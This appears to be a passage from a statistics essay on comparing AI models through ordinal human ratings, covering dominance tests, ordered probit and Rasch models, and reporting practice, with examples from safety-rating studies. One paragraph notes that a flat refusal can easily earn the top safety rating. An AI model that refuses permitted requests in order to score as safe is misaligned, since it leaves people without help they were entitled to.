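Wang and Shah also work out how much can be learned when each rater scores only one item. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better of two papers 0.9 and the worse one 0.8, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.2. If each reviewer gets one paper at random, choosing the paper with the higher score is right only half the time, because the lenient reviewer's score is always higher. But the scores differ by 0.7 when the lenient reviewer has the better paper and by only 0.5 otherwise. Wang and Shah prove that a rule that chooses at random, but favors the higher score more strongly when the difference is larger,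 always beats guessing. The advantage can be tiny, since one version of the rule is right 52% of the time in this example.

Having every rater judge both models is much more informative, because the way a rater ranks two answers is reliable even if the rater spaces the points on the scale unevenly. In the example of A and B, these rankings show that the raters are split, which the averages don't show. The size of each preference still depends on how the rater spaces the points.

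### Dominance in published safety ratings

A dominance test needs separate ratings for each model. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports 1,350 ratings by clinicians, 24% of them "high potential for harm", but the reported shares combine several chatbots, so they cannot be used to compare one chatbot with another.

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians judged four chatbots' answers to 222 questions. They found 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic and 5% unsafe, compared with 43.2% and 13% of Llama's. If every unsafe answer also counts as problematic, Claude does better than Llama on any scale that treats unsafe answers as at least as harmful as other problematic ones. The relative difference is also fairly stable. If acceptable answers score 0, Llama's average harm is between about 2.0 and 2.6 times Claude's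 on any such scale.

Yuan and colleagues used a finer scale. Three to five people rated both answers in each pair from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), without knowing which model wrote which. The older model, o3, averaged 2.46, with 85% of its ratings at 2 or higher. GPT-5 Thinking averaged 2.59, with 90% at 2 or higher.

If adjacent ratings are equally far apart, GPT-5 Thinking's lead of 0.13 is the sum of its leads in the shares of ratings that are at least 1, at least 2, and exactly 3.

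- At least 2: the lead is 0.05.
- At least 1: the share of 0s halved, so this lead is positive. It is no more than 0.05, because Yuan and colleagues report that ratings shifted away from both 0 and 1.
- Exactly 3: the remaining lead is at least 0.03, and stays above zero even if rounding hides a larger lead on the share rated at least 2.

GPT-5 Thinking thus dominates o3, and no rescoring shared by all raters can reverse the result. Each reviewer saw both models' answers to a prompt, so the result also cannot be due to one model having stricter reviewers.

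The same calculation does not settle the comparison between the two models that differed only in safety training. The model trained to give safe help led by 0.06 in average rating and by about 0.03 in the share rated at least 2, so its lead in the share rated 3 is between 0 and 0.03, or possibly slightly negative because of rounding. A negative lead would not be surprising, because a flat refusal can easily get the top safety rating, while a partial answer is more likely to seem only "borderline safe".

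## Statistical methods for ordinal ratings and what they recover

Instead of averaging ratings, evaluators can use methods that don't assume equal gaps between categories. Ordered-category regression estimates where raters divide one category from the next, while other methods use only the order of the categories. Both approaches have limits when evaluators want to know how much better one AI model is than another.

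### Ordered-category regression

Ordered-category regression uses the ratings to estimate the cutpoints on the scale of latent quality, which are also called thresholds. In the ordered probit, the version that Howcroft and Rieser use, the chance of a rating in category *k* is

P(rating = *k*) = Φ(τₖ − η) − Φ(τₖ₋₁ − η)

where the τ values are the thresholds and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve below *x*. The location of the curve is

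η = quality of the AI model + leniency of the rater + effect of the prompt

Take model A from the three-model table and set its quality to 0. Its ratings then imply thresholds of −1.04, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.28. A new variant with a quality of 0.3 gets a 4 with probability

Φ(1.28 − 0.3) − Φ(0.39 − 0.3) = 0.84 − 0.54 = 0.30

compared with 0.25 for A. If a rater is lenient by 0.5, the same variant gets a 4 from that rater with probability 0.34 and a 5 with probability 0.32 instead of 0.16. The regression attributes these extra 5s to the rater and leaves the variant's quality at 0.3.

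Rater and prompt effects are usually random effects, which means the regression treats the study's raters and prompts as samples from larger populations. The regression can also let the difference between models vary by rater and by prompt.

### Power to detect differences

Howcroft and Rieser tested whether an ordered probit model detects more real differences than a linear mixed model with the same rater and item effects, which assumes equal gaps between adjacent ratings. They fitted ordered probits to six sets of human ratings of generated text to get realistic thresholds and variation between raters and items. They then simulated comparisons of two systems on six-point scales, with 3 or 10 ratings per text and 50, 100 or 500 texts per system. Each simulated rater saw 25 texts. The true difference between the systems ranged from a quarter of the average distance between thresholds to the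 full distance.

The ordered probit detected the difference more often than the linear model in every condition, and its advantage was largest when the difference was small or the ratings were noisy. With 50 texts, it had about as much power as the linear model with 100. Real differences are often small. In the datasets that Howcroft and Rieser analysed, nine of 12 systems differed from their comparison system by less than three-quarters of the distance between thresholds. With 100 texts and three ratings of each, unless variation was low, only the ordered probit had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

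The simulated ratings came from an ordered probit model, which gives that method an advantage. Real ratings may not follow this model. None of the planned differences was zero, so the results don't show whether either method finds differences that don't exist.

### Ordinal and linear models on the same ratings

Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, collected 4,832 ratings on a seven-point scale from 216 people, most of them deaf or hard of hearing. Participants watched television clips with either the broadcast captions or captions from automatic speech recognition, with and without a delay. Thompson and colleagues ran linear mixed models and then repeated three of them as ordinal models.

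The conclusions matched except for a three-way interaction between hearing status, caption source and delay, which had a *p*-value of .056 in the linear model and .018 in the ordinal one. For the largest effects, the ordinal model gave somewhat smaller test statistics (231 against 281 for caption source), although statistics from different models are not strictly comparable. Linear and ordinal models are most likely to disagree when many ratings are at the ends of the scale. For caption quality, each end had under 21% of the ratings in every condition. Participants also rated how much they had understood. The top category had up to 37% of those ratings, but the two models still led to the same conclusions.

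This agreement concerns significance tests. On the seven-point scale, delay lowered ratings by 1.43 points for the broadcast captions and 0.39 for the automatic captions, a ratio of 3.7. The broadcast delays were also longer, typically 7 to 12 seconds compared with 2 for the automatic captions. The published comparison gives no effect sizes from the ordinal model, so readers cannot tell from it whether that model would give a similar ratio.

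An ordinal model also does not help if the analyst has already assumed equal gaps between ratings. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had 150 people rate answers by therapists and by ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama on five-point scales. They subtracted the therapist's rating from the language model's and fitted an ordinal model to the differences. The subtraction assumes equal gaps, as it does in the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

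The study reports that Gemini did worse than ChatGPT, with a coefficient of −1.16, so the odds of Gemini exceeding any given lead over the therapist were about 0.31 times ChatGPT's. But the regression lets the effect vary with experience of therapy, and this coefficient applies only to people who had never had any. For people with less than a year of therapy, the coefficient is −1.16 + 1.75 = 0.59, which favors Gemini. Wang and colleagues also surveyed 23 therapists but fitted no ordinal model to their ratings, because the sample was too small for reliable estimates.

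### Where the latent unit comes from

The estimated thresholds, and therefore the estimated gaps between categories, depend on the curve that the analyst assumes. With five categories, the four thresholds can be set to reproduce one model's ratings exactly under any continuous curve. The table gives the widths of A's middle categories under two curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The exponential curve starts at zero and has a long upper tail.

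| Assumed curve | Width of category 2 | Width of category 3 | Width of category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Exponential | 0.27 | 0.62 | 1.25 |

Both curves fit A's ratings perfectly, but category 4 is 1.4 times as wide as category 2 under the normal curve and 4.7 times as wide under the exponential.

Comparing several AI models lets us test part of the assumption. The standard ordered probit gives every model's curve the same spread, so a better model's whole curve is further up the scale. The improvement should then look the same at every threshold, but for B and C it differs between thresholds.

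| Shift from A implied by the ratings | Threshold 1/2 | Threshold 2/3 | Threshold 3/4 | Threshold 4/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

An equal-spread probit reduces each row to one number, about 0.26 for B and 0.18 for C. The gain ratio is about 1.4, close to the 1.5 from simple averages. This agreement does not confirm either ratio, because both methods reduce each improvement to a single number even though the two improvements have different shapes. Kaiser and Lepinteur note that in wellbeing research, coefficients from ordered regressions also tend to resemble those from ordinary regressions, and that very similar concerns about rescaling apply to both.

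Giving each model its own standard deviation fits the ratings better. With A's mean set to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, B has a mean of about 0.26 and a standard deviation of about 0.82, and C has a mean of about 0.19 and a standard deviation of about 1.10. Under Bond and Lang's rescaling, exp(*cq*), B and C have equal means when *c* is about 0.3, which makes each unit of latent quality count about a third more than the unit below it. This stretch is far milder than the *c* of 1.29 that Bond and Lang associate with the distribution of income. An ordered regression therefore gives a gain ratio only for its assumed curve and latent scale, however precisely it estimates the thresholds.

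The equal-spread model also assumes that two AI models' exceedance shares never truly cross. The essay *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* points out that such a model attributes any crossing to chance in a small sample. For B and C, this assumption would hide the finding that C has both more excellent answers and more very bad ones.

### Rasch models and rater severity

Rasch models come from educational testing, where examiners differ in strictness and questions differ in difficulty. The many-facet version puts items, raters and questions on a common scale:

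log [P(*k*) ÷ P(*k* − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is the amount of the property in the item, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the severity of the rater and τₖ is the threshold for moving up to category *k*. A rater one unit stricter than average has 0.37 times the average rater's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring categories. If an average rater choosing between the two would pick each half the time, the stricter rater would pick the higher one 27% of the time.

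Rasch analysts treat misfit as a sign of faults in the questions or raters, and do not adjust the model to fit the data. This approach led to the merged harm categories in the hate-speech study by Sachdeva and Boudol. In their analysis, each question has its own thresholds, which all raters in a given fit share. Each rater has one severity value, which moves all their thresholds up or down together.

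Sachdeva and Boudol also placed nine language models on the scale they had estimated from human ratings. All nine labeled comments as hateful more readily than the median human did. But one severity value per rater did not describe the models well, because it hid differences between questions. When they let severity vary by question, 30 of the 90 adjustments were significant. The models were more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech overall, and generally less likely to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide.

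Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted a similar model to the ratings that eight people and 17 language models gave 1,600 news summaries. They fitted it to each panel separately, so thresholds could differ between people and language models, but all raters within a panel shared one set. They also forced the thresholds to be in order, so the fit could not show disordered categories like those in the hate-speech ratings. The two panels' estimates of summary quality had a correlation of only 0.37. The correlation was 0.69 between estimates from the three human experts and those from the seven largest language models.

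*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordered logit with separate cutoffs for human raters and an AI judge on related latent scales. An evaluator can use this model to correct the scores of an AI judge that gives its top score to fewer answers than people do. The human raters still share one set of cutoffs.

None of these three studies estimates a separate set of thresholds for each human rater. Their models can therefore correct for a rater's strictness but not for one person's unusually wide step between 3 and 4. Estimating separate thresholds requires many ratings per person. A rater who scores 25 answers and gives 10% of them a 5 provides only two or three 5s from which to estimate the top threshold. Analysts can partly solve this by assuming that raters' thresholds vary around a common average, which pulls poorly estimated thresholds towards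 that average.

### Probability of superiority

The simplest measure that uses only the order of ratings is the probability of superiority. This is the chance that a randomly drawn rating of one model is higher than a randomly drawn rating of another, with a tie counted as half a win. In the three-model table, it is 0.57 for B over A, 0.55 for C over A and 0.52 for B over C. Any rescoring that preserves the order of the ratings leaves these figures unchanged.

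Some statistics measure how often one model is rated above another, but not by how much. A model always rated 4 gets the maximum value of 1 whether the other model is always rated 3 or always rated 1. Like win rates against a baseline, these statistics weight ratings implicitly. *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* criticises this weighting for favoring common ratings over rare ones.

Probabilities of superiority can also form a cycle. Suppose model P always gets a 3, model Q gets a 5 on 45% of answers and a 2 on the rest, and model R gets a 4 on 55% and a 1 on the rest.

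| Comparison | Probability of superiority |
|---|---|
| P over Q | 0.55 |
| Q over R | 0.70 |
| R over P | 0.55 |

Each model beats one rival and loses to the other, so none of them is best. Real models with overlapping ratings rarely produce such a clear cycle, and A, B and C produce none. Ruling out cycles entirely requires a consistent ranking of all possible distributions, and the essay cites a mathematical result that, under mild conditions, any such ranking must come from a single number for each distribution. Choosing that number means deciding how to weigh more excellent answers against more bad ones.

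### Tests of dominance

A dominance test avoids that choice by leaving two models unranked if one has a higher exceedance share at some steps and a lower share at others. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) shows why dominance rankings can be useful. It compared language models on a combination of eight automatic measures. Flan-T5 ranked sixth by average win rate but close to last by every dominance ranking, because the win rate barely reflected how bad its failures were.

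Strict dominance is hard to establish from a sample because it must hold at every point on the scale. Nitsure and colleagues therefore measure how far a comparison falls short of dominance. They divide the squared size of the violations by the total squared difference between the two distributions, so 0 means dominance by the first model and 1 by the second.

This works for measures with a meaningful unit, but applying it to rating categories brings back the problem of unequal gaps. When the categories are numbered 1 to 5, the violation ratio for B over C is 0.27, so B comes closer to dominating. When they are numbered 1, 1.5, 2, 3.5 and 5, the ratio is 0.77, so C comes closer. The theory behind the test also assumes continuous measurements, which five-category ratings are not.

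Second-order dominance is a weaker form of dominance that is more useful for ratings. One model has it over another if its average is higher under every scoring in which the gaps between adjacent ratings stay equal or shrink towards the top of the scale. An evaluator can check this by adding up the differences in exceedance shares, starting from the lowest step. For B minus C, the running totals are 0.08, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.10. None is negative, so B is ahead of C if the lower steps matter at least as much as the higher ones, whatever the exact sizes of the gaps.

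### Combining ordinal ratings with other measures

Generalised stochastic dominance extends the idea to several measures at once, some ordinal and some with a meaningful unit. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for it to compare classification algorithms. The method covers every scoring consistent with the available information. For ordinal ratings, the only requirement is that a higher category cannot score less than a lower one. For an interval measure, such as an automatic metric between 0 and 1, the scoring must also respect the sizes of differences.

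Suppose one text raises the metric from 0.2 to 0.6 and another raises it from 0.3 to 0.5, while both raise the human rating from 3 to 4. Every permitted scoring must assign at least as much value to the first improvement, because its metric gain is larger and its rating change is the same. One system dominates another if its expected score is at least as high under all permitted scorings. With a single ordinal rating, this reduces to dominance in exceedance shares, meaning that the dominant system has at least as large a share of ratings at or above each level.

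Jansen and colleagues also let the analyst set a minimum gap between distinct levels, which excludes the most extreme scorings. B then ranks above C if every gap between adjacent levels is at least 15.4% of the scale, compared with 25% if the gaps were equal. Setting a minimum gap is an alternative to limiting the nonlinearity cost and may be easier to explain to raters.

Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, applied the method to continuations of 50 encyclopedia and news texts. Each text had one continuation written by a person and five generated by a language model, each with a different method of choosing the next word. Two of the researchers rated every continuation from 1 to 5 without knowing its source, and an automatic metric served as the interval measure. In the test, none of the five methods dominated human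 writing.

This result shows only that human writing is better than each method under at least one permitted scoring, not that it is better overall. It would no longer be significant if more than one of the 50 prompts came from an unrepresentative source. Adding measures leaves more pairs of systems undecided, because two systems become incomparable whenever the measures conflict and the permitted scorings do not settle the conflict.

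### A reporting procedure

An evaluator can report most of what ratings support in four steps.

1. Publish the number of ratings in each category for every model, along with the category labels. If privacy allows, include rater and prompt identifiers so that others can fit ordinal models.
2. Report the difference in exceedance shares at every step with its uncertainty. When the same people or prompts contribute many ratings, calculate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole raters and prompts.
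3. Give the least nonlinearity cost that reverses each difference in averages, and the least cost that makes it insignificant. Kaiser and Lepinteur provide free routines for the statistics program Stata.
4. Give gain ratios as ranges at a stated cost, with a separate interval for sampling error.

The next table applies the first three steps to A, B and C, assuming 2,000 independent ratings of each model and a two-sided significance level of 5%.

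| | B against A | C against A | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages, equal gaps | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 95% interval | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.12 to 0.28 | 0.03 to 0.17 |
| Probability of superiority | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Lead at each step, in standard errors | 10.7, 8.4, 3.9, 2.0 | 1.8, 2.7, 5.2, 5.7 | 8.9, 5.7, −1.3, −3.7 |
| Least cost that reverses the sign | no reversal | no reversal | 0.26 |
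| Least cost that removes significance | none does | 0.92 | 0.07 |

B's lead over A is significant at every step, so it stays significant under any rescoring, because the standard error of a weighted sum is never larger than the same weighted sum of the standard errors. C's lead over A is less certain at the lowest step, where the 95% interval for the difference extends down to about −0.15 percentage points. Even if the true difference were that low, the lowest step would need a weight of about 0.95 to reverse C's overall lead, so an evaluator can treat C as dominating A for practical purposes.

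C's lead over B at the top step is 3.7 standard errors, so the crossing is unlikely to be sampling noise. B's lead in the average is significant with equal gaps (*p* = .006) but stops being significant at a cost of only 0.07. B's lead is also not significant (*p* = .07) under the Mann-Whitney test, which corresponds to the probability of superiority.

For the gain ratio, the evaluator has to choose how much nonlinearity to allow. No study has measured the gaps for AI outputs, so it makes sense to report several limits. The highest limit below is the upper end of the rough estimate for a five-category scale if raters stretch one end of it smoothly.

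| Highest cost allowed | Gain of B ÷ gain of C |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.10 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| 0.20 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| 0.35 | 0.9 to 2.6 |

Sampling error adds to these ranges. Even with equal gaps and 2,000 ratings per model, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.1 to 2.2. More ratings would narrow that interval but not the ranges in the table. A write-up could state that B and C both improved on A under any common scoring of the categories, that B's lead over C depends on the gaps, and that, before sampling error, B's gain was between 1.1 and 2.0 times C's at costs up to 0.20.
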